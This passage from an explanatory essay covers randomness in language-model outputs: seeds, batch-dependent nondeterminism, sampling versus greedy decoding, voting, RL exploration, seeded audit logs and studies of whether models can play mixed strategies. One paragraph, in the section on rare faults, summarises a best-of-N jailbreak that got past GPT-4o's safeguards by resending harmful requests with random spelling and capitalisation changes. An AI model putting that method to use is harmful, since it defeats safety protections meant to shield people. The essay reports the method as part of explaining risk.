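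The draw normally uses a pseudorandom generator, a program that turns a starting number, the seed, into a stream of numbers that look random. In an example from Raschka (2026), a model always continues a sentence about cold weather with "overcast" when the seed is 42 and with "grey" when it is 99. A model with a fixed seed is therefore, in principle, a deterministic program, and taking the seed from a random source amounts to choosing one such program at random.

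### Variation that nobody chose

Greedy decoding involves no random draw, so the same request should always get the same answer. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) shows that it often doesn't. Horace He and colleagues asked the model Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts, the most common of which came up 78 times. All 1,000 agreed for the first 102 tokens, up to the place of Feynman's birth, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

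The cause is rounding. A computer keeps a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the total. Suppose it keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 and adds a 4, it gets 1,004, which it rounds back to 1,000. The same happens with the second 4, so the total is 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

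The order of addition changes with the load on the server. To save time, a server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and it splits up the sums differently depending on the batch size. In an example from *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), two processing units may share the sum for a single request, one adding *a* and *b* and the other *c* and *d*. In a batch of four, there are enough rows to occupy both units, so each adds whole rows from left to right. The answer to one user's question can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service.

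Many engineers had instead blamed the unpredictable order in which the parallel parts of a graphics processor finish their work. Thinking Machines Lab rejects this explanation for ordinary text generation, noting that the same matrix multiplication, run repeatedly on the same data, gives results that are identical to the last bit. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the calculation can be deterministic for a given batch even though the user cannot choose which batch the request joins.

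Such tiny errors matter only when two tokens are almost tied, but one switched token is enough to change the text that follows. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time and then again on a busy server, with 512 tokens for each answer. The two versions of an answer typically matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference, most pairs had almost no matching tokens at the same positions.

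This accidental variation is a poor way to randomise. Nobody chose its odds, which were 992 to 8 where the answers in the Feynman test first diverged, and they change with the traffic. Other users contribute to that traffic, so an agent that needed to hide its choice from them couldn't count on the result being independent of what they do.

### The price of identical answers

Thinking Machines Lab fixed this by rewriting the arithmetic routines to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these "batch-invariant" routines, all 1,000 texts about Feynman were identical. The new routines were slower, though. A smaller model took 26 seconds to write 1,000 short texts with the ordinary routines, 55 seconds with the first version of the new ones, and 42 seconds after some improvement.

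The two best-known open programs for serving language models, SGLang and vLLM, both adopted the idea. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced SGLang's version within weeks, and *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) puts its overhead at about 34 per cent. vLLM's manual page *Batch Invariance* still labels the feature a beta. The slowdown can be much larger on a busy server. Gond and colleagues found that a batch of 11 requests normally produced 931 tokens per second, but only 415 when one request had to be repeatable, because the whole batch then went through the slower routines. Zhao and colleagues measured losses of up to 74 per cent.

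Both teams offer faster methods. Gond and colleagues let the server generate text at full speed, then recheck it in blocks of a fixed size and redo it from the first mismatch. More than half of requests never need any text redone. Zhao and colleagues run the first pass over each prompt separately, then pad every batch to one fixed size with dummy entries so that the arithmetic never changes. Their system handled 15 to 324 per cent more work than batch-invariant routines.

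The problem isn't fully solved, however. Servers also save time by reusing stored calculations when a new prompt begins in the same way as an earlier one. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) finds that this can change an answer even when each request runs alone. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) set a strict standard that covers such shortcuts, under which the same prompt and the same state of the random generator must produce exactly the same scores, however the server organises the work. They tested four deterministic set-ups of vLLM and SGLang on two models. On Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four passed every comparison, but on Gemma 3 4B all four failed some comparisons of every kind. The test counts any difference in the scores, so many of these failures would never change a word. Qin and colleagues' own system passed all 5,488 of their comparisons on seven models, though it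 runs more slowly than the ordinary modes.

These differences can distort comparisons between models. *Same Request, Different Answer* cites a study in which benchmark results moved by up to 16.6 points when only the serving software changed. So a lead of two or three points on a leaderboard may be weak evidence that one model is better.

Customers of commercial models increasingly can't ask for greedy decoding. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* notice states that requests under the October 2026 version of its interface return an error if they set a temperature. Under earlier versions, newer Claude models already accepted only the default temperature. A user in *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes a similar error from GPT-5 mini, which accepts only temperature 1.

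### Questions with one right answer

Suppose a model has to answer a question to which exactly one of three answers is right, and it gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Suppose also that it is calibrated, meaning that answers to which it gives 60 per cent are right 60 per cent of the time, and so on. If it always gives its likeliest answer, it is right 60 per cent of the time. If it draws an answer with those probabilities, it is right with probability

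0.6 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.46.

At temperature 0.5 the figure is 53 per cent, and at temperature 2 it is 40 per cent. The averaging argument applies here too, and sampling is the same mistake as matching the proportions of the deck, as Yudkowsky's card guesser did. In general, a sampled answer is right with probability Σ*p*ᵢ², which can't exceed the largest *p*ᵢ.

The loss is small when the model gives one answer a probability close to 1. With two possible answers of probability *p* and 1 − *p*, where *p* is the larger, the loss is (1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1). That is about one percentage point at *p* = 0.99 and at most 12.5 points, at *p* = 0.75. This may help explain why Matthew Renze and Erhan Guven (2024) found that changing the temperature between 0 and 1 had no statistically significant effect on language models' scores on multiple-choice exam questions.

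If the model is badly calibrated, sampling can even do better than always giving the model's top answer. Suppose the three answers are actually right 20, 70 and 10 per cent of the time. The model's top answer is then right 20 per cent of the time, and a random draw from the model's probabilities is right 34 per cent of the time. But this is a reason to correct the probabilities, since someone who knew the true ones would always give the second answer and be right 70 per cent of the time.

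### The likeliest token and the likeliest answer

Greedy decoding picks the most likely next token at each step, but most answers take more than one token, so it can miss the most likely answer. It is therefore not necessarily the right setting for factual questions.

Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia. It begins with "Sydney" with probability 0.4, with "Canberra" with probability 0.35 and with "It's" with probability 0.25, and after "It's" it always continues with "Canberra". Greedy decoding answers "Sydney" every time, but the model's total probability for Canberra is 0.6, so a random draw is right 60 per cent of the time. The averaging argument still holds, because the best plan is always to give the answer with the highest total probability, which is deterministic but is not the same as greedy decoding.

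The model also can't easily find its most probable answer by search, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ possible texts of ten tokens, and many of them express the same answer in different words. The gap between the most probable text and the most probable answer can be even wider when a model reasons before it answers, since the most probable line of reasoning may lead to a wrong number while hundreds of less probable ones lead to the right one.

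Greedy decoding can also make the text worse. Ari Holtzman and colleagues showed in 2019 that text generated by always seeking the most probable continuation tends to fall into dull, repetitive loops. When DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, it recommended a temperature of about 0.6 to prevent endless repetition.

### Ten tries and a checker

Variation pays best when something can tell good answers from bad ones. A programmer can run a test suite on a piece of code, and a proof checker can go through a formal proof line by line. If each try succeeds with probability 0.2, independently of the others, the chance that ten tries contain at least one success is

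1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89.

Twenty-one tries bring it to 99 per cent. Ten greedy runs, apart from accidents of arithmetic, are one try repeated ten times.

Bradley Brown and colleagues measured this on real programming problems in *Large Language Monkeys* (2024). One model solved 15.9 per cent of the problems with one attempt at each and 56 per cent with 250 attempts at each. In AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, language models propose changes to a program, and an automatic evaluator scores the results and keeps the better ones. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method known since 1969.

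The 89 per cent figure holds only if every problem has the same success rate. If a model always solves one problem in five and never solves the other four, its average rate is also 0.2, but ten tries still solve only one in five. The checker also has to be good. Suppose it accepts every right answer and 5 per cent of wrong ones, and you take the first answer that passes. At a success rate of 0.2 per try, that answer is right 83 per cent of the time. On a hard problem with a success rate of 0.001, it is right only 2 per cent of the time, because the wrong answers that pass far outnumber the right ones.

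The tries don't have to be random as long as they differ. Ten seeds fixed in advance work as well as ten fresh ones, provided nobody chooses the problems with those seeds in mind. A systematic search that never repeats a failed attempt would work even better. Sampling is popular because, like Thompson sampling in the clinic, it doesn't require a plan for what to vary.

### Voting

Even without a checker, a model can answer the same question many times and give the most common answer. This avoids the problem with greedy decoding because it estimates each answer's total probability over all the ways of reaching it. In the example with the capital of Australia, one draw is right 60 per cent of the time, a majority of 11 draws 75 per cent and a majority of 101 about 98 per cent.

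Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced the method for reasoning problems in 2022 under the name self-consistency. On a set of school mathematics problems, Google's PaLM model got 56.5 per cent right with greedy decoding and 74.4 per cent with a vote among 40 sampled solutions. Voting also helps newer models. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that R1-Zero, a version of its reasoning model, averaged 71.0 per cent on a hard mathematics competition with one sample per question and 86.7 per cent with a vote among 64.

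Voting only finds the answer the model gives most often, though, and that answer may be wrong. Suppose the model gives three answers with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and each is right that often. A single draw is then right 46 per cent of the time and a vote among three draws 49 per cent, and no number of draws can raise this above 60. If the model instead gives the right answer 40 per cent of the time and the same wrong answer the other 60, voting lowers accuracy from 40 per cent with one draw to about 2 per cent with 101.

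### Different ideas

Someone looking for a title, a research topic or a plot wants answers that differ, because ten copies of a good idea are worth little more than one. The value of the list then isn't the sum of the values of its items. A thousand people who each ask for one idea also do better if the model draws separately for each of them, like the two identical programs that had to choose different tasks.

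Models provide less of this variety than you might expect from their randomness. Chenglei Si and colleagues (2024) had a language model generate 4,000 research ideas on each topic, and only about 200 were not near-duplicates. Liwei Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most of the answers compared time to a river and nearly all the rest compared it to a weaver, so switching to a different company's model added little variety.

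Raising the temperature is a crude remedy. A token that is 10,000 times less likely than the top one at temperature 1 is only 100 times less likely at temperature 2. Since tens of thousands of tokens in the vocabulary make no sense at a given point, the text starts to become incoherent before the ideas get much more original. Sampling also picks words rather than ideas, so a model can phrase the same river metaphor in many ways.

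### Exploration in training

Developers train reasoning models largely by trial and error. In a common method, the model writes several solutions to a problem, a program marks each as right or wrong, and training makes the solutions that scored above the group's average more likely. If all the solutions are the same, none scores above average and the model learns nothing. If each solution independently has a 20 per cent chance of being right, a group of eight contains both right and wrong ones about 83 per cent of the time.

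Training tends to reduce the variety it depends on. Ganqu Cui and colleagues (2025) tracked models' entropy during training. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads probability over the possible next tokens. Without intervention, it fell sharply early in training, and the models' scores levelled off with it. Yang Yue and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after this kind of training. The trained models solved more problems when given one try at each, but the original models solved more when given enough tries. This suggests that training had mostly concentrated probability on solutions the models could already find. Mingjie Liu and colleagues (2025) dispute that this is a general limit. In *ProRL*, they trained a model for much longer, with steps to preserve variety, and report that it solved problems the original model failed no matter how many tries it had.

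Accidental variation is harmful here, even though deliberate variation is essential. To adjust a model correctly, the training method needs the probability of each solution at the time the model wrote it, much as Exp3 divides each loss by the probability of having picked that option. Developers usually generate solutions with one program and train with another, and the two round numbers differently, so they compute different probabilities. In an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, the model's reward collapsed partway through training when the method did not correct for this mismatch. The reward rose smoothly when the method corrected for it or when the two programs agreed exactly. The solutions were still drawn at random in every case. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* reports that exact agreement made a training run 2.4 times slower. Even so, according to Qin and colleagues, DeepSeek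 has built batch-invariant routines into the training of its V4 model.

### When the training objective itself rewards a mixture

Many developers also train models on rewards that stand for human approval. Since the reward is only an approximation of what people want, they usually add a penalty for moving away from a reference model, often the model as it was before this stage. For a given request, let π₀(*y*) be the reference model's probability of answer *y*, π(*y*) the new model's, and *r*(*y*) the reward. The aim is to maximise

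J(π) = Σ π(*y*) *r*(*y*) − β Σ π(*y*) ln(π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)).

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the two are the same. The constant β sets how large the penalty for that distance is.

To find the best π, define

π\*(*y*) = π₀(*y*) exp(*r*(*y*)/β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of π₀(*y*) exp(*r*(*y*)/β) over all answers, so that the probabilities of π\* add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives *r*(*y*) = β ln(π\*(*y*)/π₀(*y*)) + β ln Z. Putting this into J, the terms with π₀ cancel and leave

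J(π) = β ln Z − β Σ π(*y*) ln(π(*y*)/π\*(*y*)).

The first term doesn't depend on π. The second is β times the distance from π to π\*, so J is highest only when π = π\*. π\* gives some probability to every answer the reference model might give, so the unique best policy is random unless the reference model was already deterministic.

Suppose the reference model gives two answers with equal probability, with a reward of 1 for the first and 0 for the second, and β = 1. The best policy gives the first answer 73 per cent of the time and scores 0.62. Always giving the first answer scores 1 − ln 2, or 0.31, which is worse than the 0.5 scored by the unchanged reference model. With a smaller penalty of β = 0.1, the best policy gives the first answer more than 99.99 per cent of the time.

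A random mixture is optimal here because the penalty isn't linear in the probabilities, so the third assumption of the averaging argument fails. A user who wants one answer and trusts the reward would still be better off with the highest-reward answer. The penalty makes sense if the reward can't be trusted that far, and it then works somewhat like a quantiliser. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, π\* can make no answer more than exp(1/β) times as likely as under the reference model. That factor is 2.7 for β = 1 but about 22,000 for β = 0.1, so a weak penalty guarantees very little.

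Without the penalty, the averaging argument applies again. If every correct solution earns 1 and every incorrect one earns 0, a model that always gives the same correct solution does as well as one that varies among a hundred correct solutions. Such a reward does nothing to preserve variety, which fits what Cui and colleagues observed.

### Rare faults

Suppose a company's chatbot has a 1 in 1,000 chance, each time it answers, of promising a refund that the company doesn't offer. The chance that this happens at least once in 1,000 conversations is

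1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

The same formula applies to ten tries and a checker. There, one good answer was enough because someone could throw away the other nine. The chatbot's answers all reach customers, so even one bad answer in 1,000 can do damage. A test of 100 conversations in advance has a 90 per cent chance of missing the fault, and it takes about 3,000 to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once.

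Variation hurts most when an adversary does the checking. John Hughes and colleagues (2024) repeatedly sent language models harmful requests, with random changes to the spelling and capital letters, until one got through. Within 10,000 tries, they got past GPT-4o's safeguards on 89 per cent of the requests. Part of that success comes from the altered wording, but a model that refuses 99.9 per cent of the time offers little protection against someone who can ask 10,000 times.

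Lowering the temperature helps if the fault starts with a single unlikely token. If a token has a probability of 0.001 at temperature 1 and there is only one alternative, lowering the temperature to 0.5 cuts that probability to about one in a million. But if the fault is the model's most likely answer to a particular question, greedy decoding makes it certain. Everyone who asks that question, and nobody else, then gets the false promise. That may be no better for customers on average, but a developer who has seen the fault once can reproduce it and check whether a fix has worked.

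Investigators need the same ability. Gond and colleagues list auditing and evaluation among the few tasks that require repeatable output, and think creative work is better off without it. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) goes further, with a subtitle that begins "Why Deterministic Inference Kills". Much of this conflict disappears once we separate repeatable answers from greedy ones. In an example from vLLM's manual, a request at temperature 0.7 with a fixed seed gets the same answer every time. A different seed may give a different answer, which is also repeatable.

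### A secret seed with a log

An operator can use this to keep answers unpredictable to outsiders while letting an auditor rerun any of them.

1. The operator generates a long secret key at random and publishes a fingerprint of it, a code that anyone can compute from the key but that nobody can feasibly turn back into the key.
2. It numbers every request and feeds the key and the number into a standard cryptographic function. The result is the seed for that request.
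3. It logs the request, the number, the settings, and the exact versions of the model, software and hardware.
4. An auditor later receives the key, checks it against the fingerprint, recomputes the seed and runs the request again.

The operator should change the key regularly so that anyone who receives an old key can't use it to predict new answers. Publishing the fingerprint first stops the operator from choosing a key afterwards that gives a convenient result. Numbering the requests guards against the operator asking the same question twenty times and reporting only the answer it liked, as a researcher might redraw lots in private. An auditor would notice the nineteen missing numbers, as long as the operator can't reset the count.

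Keeping the seed secret matters as much as keeping the guard's schedule secret did. Gond and colleagues remark that many developers set their seed to 42. An outsider who guesses that seed and has a copy of the model and the prompt can compute the answer in advance. Using one seed for everybody also gives users who ask the same question the same reply, which defeats the purpose of sampling for variety. Even a secret seed gives little protection if the model gives one answer with probability 0.99, because an outsider who guesses that answer will nearly always be right.

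Anthropic already uses secret pseudorandom draws on a large scale to put a watermark in Claude's choice of words. This is how it complies with European rules, which have required providers to mark AI-generated text since August 2026. Blopig's *Claude now watermarks its text* explains that the numbers that decide each draw come from a secret key and the last few tokens. Someone with the key can recompute these numbers and test whether a text fits them more closely than chance would explain. Anthropic says readers don't notice the watermark. The test shows only that the text probably came from the model, so an auditor who wants to rerun a request also needs the log.

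The rerun also needs a server that does its arithmetic the same way every time. The random numbers have to be tied to the request, as in Zhao and colleagues' system, rather than to the request's place in a changing batch. Zhao and colleagues don't promise identical results on different hardware or new software versions, so the operator has to keep the old set-up. The operator also has to keep the model. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2026, a year after its release, and although the company has committed to preserving its models' weights, outsiders can no longer send requests to Opus 4.1.

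With all this in place, an auditor can confirm what the model wrote. She can also change one detail of a request, such as an applicant's sex, keep the same seed, and see whether the recommendation changes. A single comparison could mislead her, because one different token early on can change everything that follows. She should repeat the comparison with several hundred seeds and compare how often each version of the applicant gets a favourable answer.

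## Can language models carry out a mixed strategy?

To play a mixed strategy, an agent must find the right probabilities and then make choices that follow them. In the guarding example, the defender must work out that the guard should spend three-quarters of nights at the first target, then use something like a die to decide where to send the guard tonight. She could be good at one of these tasks and bad at the other. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, tested the two abilities separately in six language models. Without help, none of the models did either reliably, but all six could follow a given mixture closely when they had a tool that supplied random numbers.

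### Why drawing tokens at random isn't enough

When a language model picks each token at random, it draws from its own token probabilities, which need not match the mixture that the situation calls for.

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o, when told to answer A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, answered A in all 200 calls. For some requests of this kind, the top token's score was more than 14 above the next one's. Under the softmax rule, a gap of 14 makes the top token about 1.2 million times as likely as the next at temperature 1. Reducing those odds to 7 to 3 would take a temperature of 14/ln(7/3), or about 16.5. The interface allows at most 2, where the odds are still about 1,100 to 1.

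A model that reasons before it answers makes many more random draws, so its reasoning varies from run to run. Its answer varies only if the reasoning reaches different conclusions. If the reasoning ends by recommending heads in 98 of 100 runs, the model plays heads about 98 per cent of the time, because the final word it draws almost always matches the recommendation it has just written.

Having a model imagine a coin toss before answering doesn't help much, because the imagined toss is biased too. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it gave 42 in 78 per cent of calls. When they ruled out 42, it gave 37 in 52 per cent. When they asked it to follow several prescribed mixtures, on average 52 per cent of its answers would have had to change to match the target. Telling the model to draw a number in its reasoning and apply a rule to that number reduced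 this figure only to 48 per cent.

### When 49 per cent means never

Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, asked eight models to answer "1" with a stated probability and "0" otherwise, with 100 separate calls for each probability. The share of 1s stayed near zero for requested probabilities below 50 per cent and jumped to nearly 100 per cent above that, rather than rising steadily as it would if the models had followed the instruction. At a requested 45 per cent, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "1" twice in 100 calls. Raising its temperature from 1 to the maximum of 2 made almost no difference.

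The models' bias towards certain words affected their choices only when the requested probabilities were equal. Gemini almost always chose "sun" when asked to choose between "sun" and "moon" with equal probability. When Yang and Zhang lowered the requested probability of "sun" to 49 per cent, Gemini never chose it. It was treating the request as a question about which word had the higher probability.

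Asking for ten answers in one reply brought the average closer to the target, but the lists were too regular. With a requested probability of 15 per cent, independent draws would produce no 1s in about 20 per cent of lists, a single 1 in 35 per cent, and three or more in 18 per cent. Most of the models produced a single 1 far more often than that, so an opponent who has already seen a 1 in one of their lists can be fairly sure that the rest are zeros. Qwen 3 produced no 1s in 98.8 per cent of its lists.

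In another test, the models had to work out the mixture themselves. A fragment of genetic material matches genes A and B equally well. Of the earlier fragments that matched only one gene, 1,000 matched A and 1,500 matched B. To keep the totals in proportion, a program should assign the ambiguous fragment to A with probability 0.4. All five models that Yang and Zhang tested worked out this probability, then chose B nearly every time. If 1,000 such fragments all went to B, A's share would fall from 40 per cent to 29.

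A program that received all 1,000 fragments could send 400 of them to A. Separate calls can't, because each receives only its own fragment. They are in the same position as the two identical programs that had to choose different tasks.

### Matching pennies with a tempting prize

Foster used a game from experiments that Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt published in 2001. Row wants to match Column (Top with Left, or Bottom with Right), and Column wants to avoid a match. The first amount in each cell goes to Row.

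| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | *ku*, *u* | *u*, 2*u* |
| Row plays Bottom | *u*, 2*u* | 2*u*, *u* |

The base prize *u* was $10, $100 or $1,000, and the multiplier *k* was 2, 4 or 8. With *u* = $10 and *k* = 8, Row wins $80 if the players choose Top and Left.

Let *p* be the probability that Row plays Top. Column then earns an average of (2 − *p*)*u* from Left and (1 + *p*)*u* from Right, and these are equal when *p* = ½. Let *q* be the probability that Column plays Left. Row then earns an average of (1 − *q* + *kq*)*u* from Top and (2 − *q*)*u* from Bottom, and these are equal when *kq* = 1, so *q* = 1/*k*.

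Raising *k* makes Top more tempting, but at equilibrium Row still plays it half the time, because only Column's prizes determine Row's mixture. Column must play Left less often as *k* rises, from half the time when *k* = 2 to a quarter when *k* = 4 and an eighth when *k* = 8. The game can therefore show whether a player reasons about its opponent's prizes or is drawn to its own.

The six models were three with public weights (Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.8 27B and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning) and three commercial models (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash). Each model played both roles and made every decision in a new conversation. The prompt described a single simultaneous choice against "another participant" and did not mention mixing.

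With *k* = 8, the models reasoned and then chose Top in 95 to 99.7 per cent of replies, compared with 96 per cent of human subjects in Goeree and Holt's experiment. As Column, some models came much closer to equilibrium, which is to choose Left 12.5 per cent of the time. Gemma chose it 14.7 per cent of the time and Haiku 16.7 per cent. Gemini never chose Left, and Nemotron chose it 46.9 per cent of the time.

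Foster read 68 of the replies in full. All 48 from Gemma, Qwen and Haiku tried to calculate the equilibrium, nearly always succeeded, and then argued for a single action. One Gemma reply noted that in equilibrium it would be flipping a coin, continued "But since I have to pick one", and chose Top. Many of the replies that chose Right cited its higher equilibrium probability, but that reasoning leads to choosing Right every time instead of seven times in eight.

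Gemini instead based its replies on predictions of what the opponent would do. As Row, it predicted that Column would play Left often enough to make Top worthwhile. As Column, it predicted that Row would try for the large prize, so it played Right. Both predictions can't be right if Gemini plays itself, because Column would play Right and Row should then switch to Bottom.

### Labels and the order of options

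A model's answer can depend on what an option is called and where it appears in the prompt. To control for this, Foster presented each decision in 12 versions, combining three pairs of letters, both ways of assigning the letters to the actions, and both orders.

When *k* = 2, the two actions are equally attractive, and Gemma playing Row always chose the action listed first. Top came first in half the prompts, so Gemma chose it in exactly half of its 1,440 replies. That matches the equilibrium frequency, but anyone who knew the prompt could have predicted every choice.

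The letters used to label actions had large effects on the models' choices when they answered without reasoning. Nemotron chose an action 48 percentage points more often when its label was Z rather than W, and Qwen chose an action 29 points less often when its label was J rather than F.

*The Illusion of Randomness* (Guo, Lv and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on rock-paper-scissors. Each model played 100 separate games, working out the equilibrium and then picking a move in each one. All 20 correctly said that each move should have a probability of one third. GPT-4 Turbo came closest to playing that way, but about 11 per cent of its moves would have had to change to make the three equally common. If a fair die had chosen the moves, that figure would have been about 6 per cent on average. Qwen2.5-Max made the same move every time.

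One suspected cause was word frequency, since a model might favour the word that appeared most often in its training text. "Paper" is the most common of the three in large collections of text, yet most models favoured rock. When Guo and colleagues replaced the names of the moves with random strings of ten letters, the choices were still far from even. The order of the moves also affected some models' choices. GPT-4.5 tended to pick whatever beat the first move on the list, so when rock came first, it played paper about 70 per cent of the time, which an opponent who noticed the pattern could have exploited by playing scissors.

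### Following a given mixture

The game does not show whether a model has chosen the wrong mixture or failed to carry out the right one, so Foster also gave the models a task with no opponent and no prizes. Foster asked them to choose one letter with a stated probability and the other letter otherwise, and tested nine probabilities from 1 to 99 per cent.

When the two probabilities differed, the models nearly always chose the more likely letter. After reasoning, Haiku, Gemini, Gemma and Qwen always chose it, and Luna did in all but 6 of 960 replies. Always choosing the more likely option would be the best strategy for guessing the colour of the next card in a deck, but the models had been told to mix the two letters.

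Reasoning made some models less random. Qwen missed the target by an average of 9.1 percentage points when it answered at once and by 18.4 when it reasoned first. A higher temperature improved Qwen's immediate answers, but only by pushing them towards an even split. This moves a model away from the target when the target is further from an even split than the model's own choices are. In the game with *k* = 8, raising the temperature moved Gemma's share of Left from 28.1 to 31.7 per cent, further from the required 12.5.

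A model can balance its choices only if it can see the earlier ones, so Foster also had the models make ten decisions in a row with their previous choices visible. With a target of one half, five of the six models switched letters between consecutive decisions 80 to 99 per cent of the time. All 48 of Gemma's sequences contained exactly five of each letter, an even split that ten fair coin flips produce only about a quarter of the time. With a target of one third, Gemma chose the named letter exactly three times in 44 of 48 sequences, compared with about 12 expected from independent draws. Haiku hardly used its earlier choices. In 960 decisions with unequal probabilities, it chose the less likely letter 5 times, whereas following the instructions would have produced about 166 such choices.

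Alternating is a poor way to play because an opponent can predict each switch. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, had open models play each other for 50 rounds, with a prompt that stated the even mixture. The larger models got close to the correct frequencies by alternating. In some runs at temperature zero, one player won every round even though both matched the correct frequencies exactly. This can happen if the two alternate in step and their pennies always match.

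### What a random-number tool fixes

Foster then offered the models a tool that returned a random number between 0 and 1, and told them in the prompt that they could use the tool, ignore it, or interpret the number however they liked.

In the task with given probabilities, the models used the tool almost every time. They usually applied the correct rule, choosing the named letter if the number was below its stated probability. Their average error fell from 15–19 percentage points to 0.9–3, about what chance would produce in samples of that size.

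In the game, each model had to decide for itself whether a random number was useful. Haiku used the tool in nearly every decision. Gemma used it in 98 per cent of decisions when *k* = 2 but in only 7 per cent at the higher values of *k*, where the large prize gave it a reason to prefer one action. Gemma therefore used the tool mostly to break ties, which gains nothing, by the averaging argument. Gemini used it every time at *k* = 2, in 87 per cent of decisions at *k* = 4 and 38 per cent at *k* = 8.

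To measure how much an opponent could gain from the remaining errors, Foster split the replies to each prompt in half, found the opponent's best fixed choice against one half and measured its payoff against the other. The table gives the models' choices at *k* = 8 and the opponent's gain, averaged over all versions of the game, as a percentage of the equilibrium payoff. In each pair, the first number is without the tool and the second is with it.

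| Model | Top as Row (%) | Left as Column (%) | Opponent's gain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 95.0, 55.0 | 16.7, 10.6 | 25.8, −1.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 97.5, 58.3 | 23.1, 15.6 | 23.6, 3.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.9, 78.1 | 0.0, 0.3 | 15.9, 6.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 99.7, 99.0 | 14.7, 9.0 | 24.1, 11.1 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 99.4, 73.7 | 1.6, 8.5 | 21.5, 3.9 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 96.9, 52.8 | 46.9, 30.6 | 56.2, 13.7 |
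| Equilibrium | 50 | 12.5 | 0 |

With the tool, the gains against Haiku and Luna were too small to distinguish from zero. For Luna, part of the reason is that Foster collected smaller samples from commercial models, since the estimated gain is almost the same as the gain against Qwen and could be as high as 9 per cent.

A model's distance from the equilibrium frequencies is a poor guide to how much an opponent can win from it. With the tool, Gemini's frequencies were on average more than twice as far from equilibrium as Nemotron's, but opponents gained twice as much from Nemotron. At *k* = 8, a Column player who always plays Right raises Row's best average only from 1.875*u* to 2*u*, but one who plays Left 30.6 per cent of the time, as Nemotron did, lets Row average about 3.1*u* by always playing Top.

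The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the random numbers, because the prompt that offered the tool also mentioned randomness, which may have led some models to mix.

### Knowing when to use a random choice

A year earlier, *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (Yang, 2025) also supplied the random draws, so a model only had to decide whether to use them. In its game, two players each have seven horses, with speeds from 1 to 7. In every round, both pick a horse they haven't yet raced, and the faster horse wins a point. If the horses tie, the players split the point.

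A fixed order is easy to beat. If your opponent always races his horses from fastest to slowest, you can lose the first round with your slowest horse, then win each of the other six with a horse one step faster than his. He can prevent this by choosing his order at random. Each of your horses is then equally likely to meet any of his, whatever order you choose, so the points split evenly on average.

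In every round, the system privately suggested a random horse to each model. The two weaker models mostly ignored the suggestions, even when told that choosing at random was an equilibrium. One of them, Doubao 1.5 Pro, kept racing its fastest horses early and didn't adapt. The three stronger models (GPT-4.1, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash) followed the suggestions more often when told about the equilibrium, at least when they played one another. Against weaker opponents, they stopped choosing at random and exploited patterns in their opponents' play.

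Yang cites this as one sign that the models don't reason robustly about randomising, but exploiting habits is the better strategy against an opponent who doesn't adapt. The effect of the hint is weak evidence of understanding, because a model that follows a strong hint may only be following instructions. Without the hint, o4-mini first guessed that random play was the equilibrium, then rejected that idea after further reasoning. The measure counts only agreement with the suggested horse, so a model that mixed in some other way would look as if it hadn't randomised.

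### Is training to blame?

Yang and Zhang suggest that models avoid mixing because developers train them by reinforcement learning on questions with one correct answer. They didn't test this, but it is plausible. By the averaging argument, if a grader scores each reply separately, mixing can't earn a higher expected reward than always giving the best reply. The grader also can't tell from one reply whether the model drew it with the right probability, because A and B are both possible results of a 70–30 draw. To reward mixing in the right proportions, a developer would have to score many replies together.

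Jang and colleagues offer more direct evidence because they compared models before and after developers trained them to follow instructions. They again measured the share of answers that would have to change to match a requested mixture. After that training, the share rose from 19 to 34 per cent for a Llama model, from 20 to 45 for a Mistral model and from 20 to 54 for a Qwen model. It was 17 per cent for another version of the same Qwen model, which had extra training on other text but none on instructions.

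OLMo 2's developers released a version from each stage of training, so the stages can be compared. The share was 24 per cent at the start, 32 after training on example answers, 41 after training on preferences between answers, and 44 after reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check. Reinforcement learning, the stage that Yang and Zhang suspect, therefore added the least, though newer reasoning models probably go through much more of it. The results fit better if any training that teaches a model to give one good answer to each request has this effect, not reinforcement learning alone. That can't be the whole explanation, because the original models also failed when the mixture had five options and unequal probabilities.

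### Was choosing Top a mistake?

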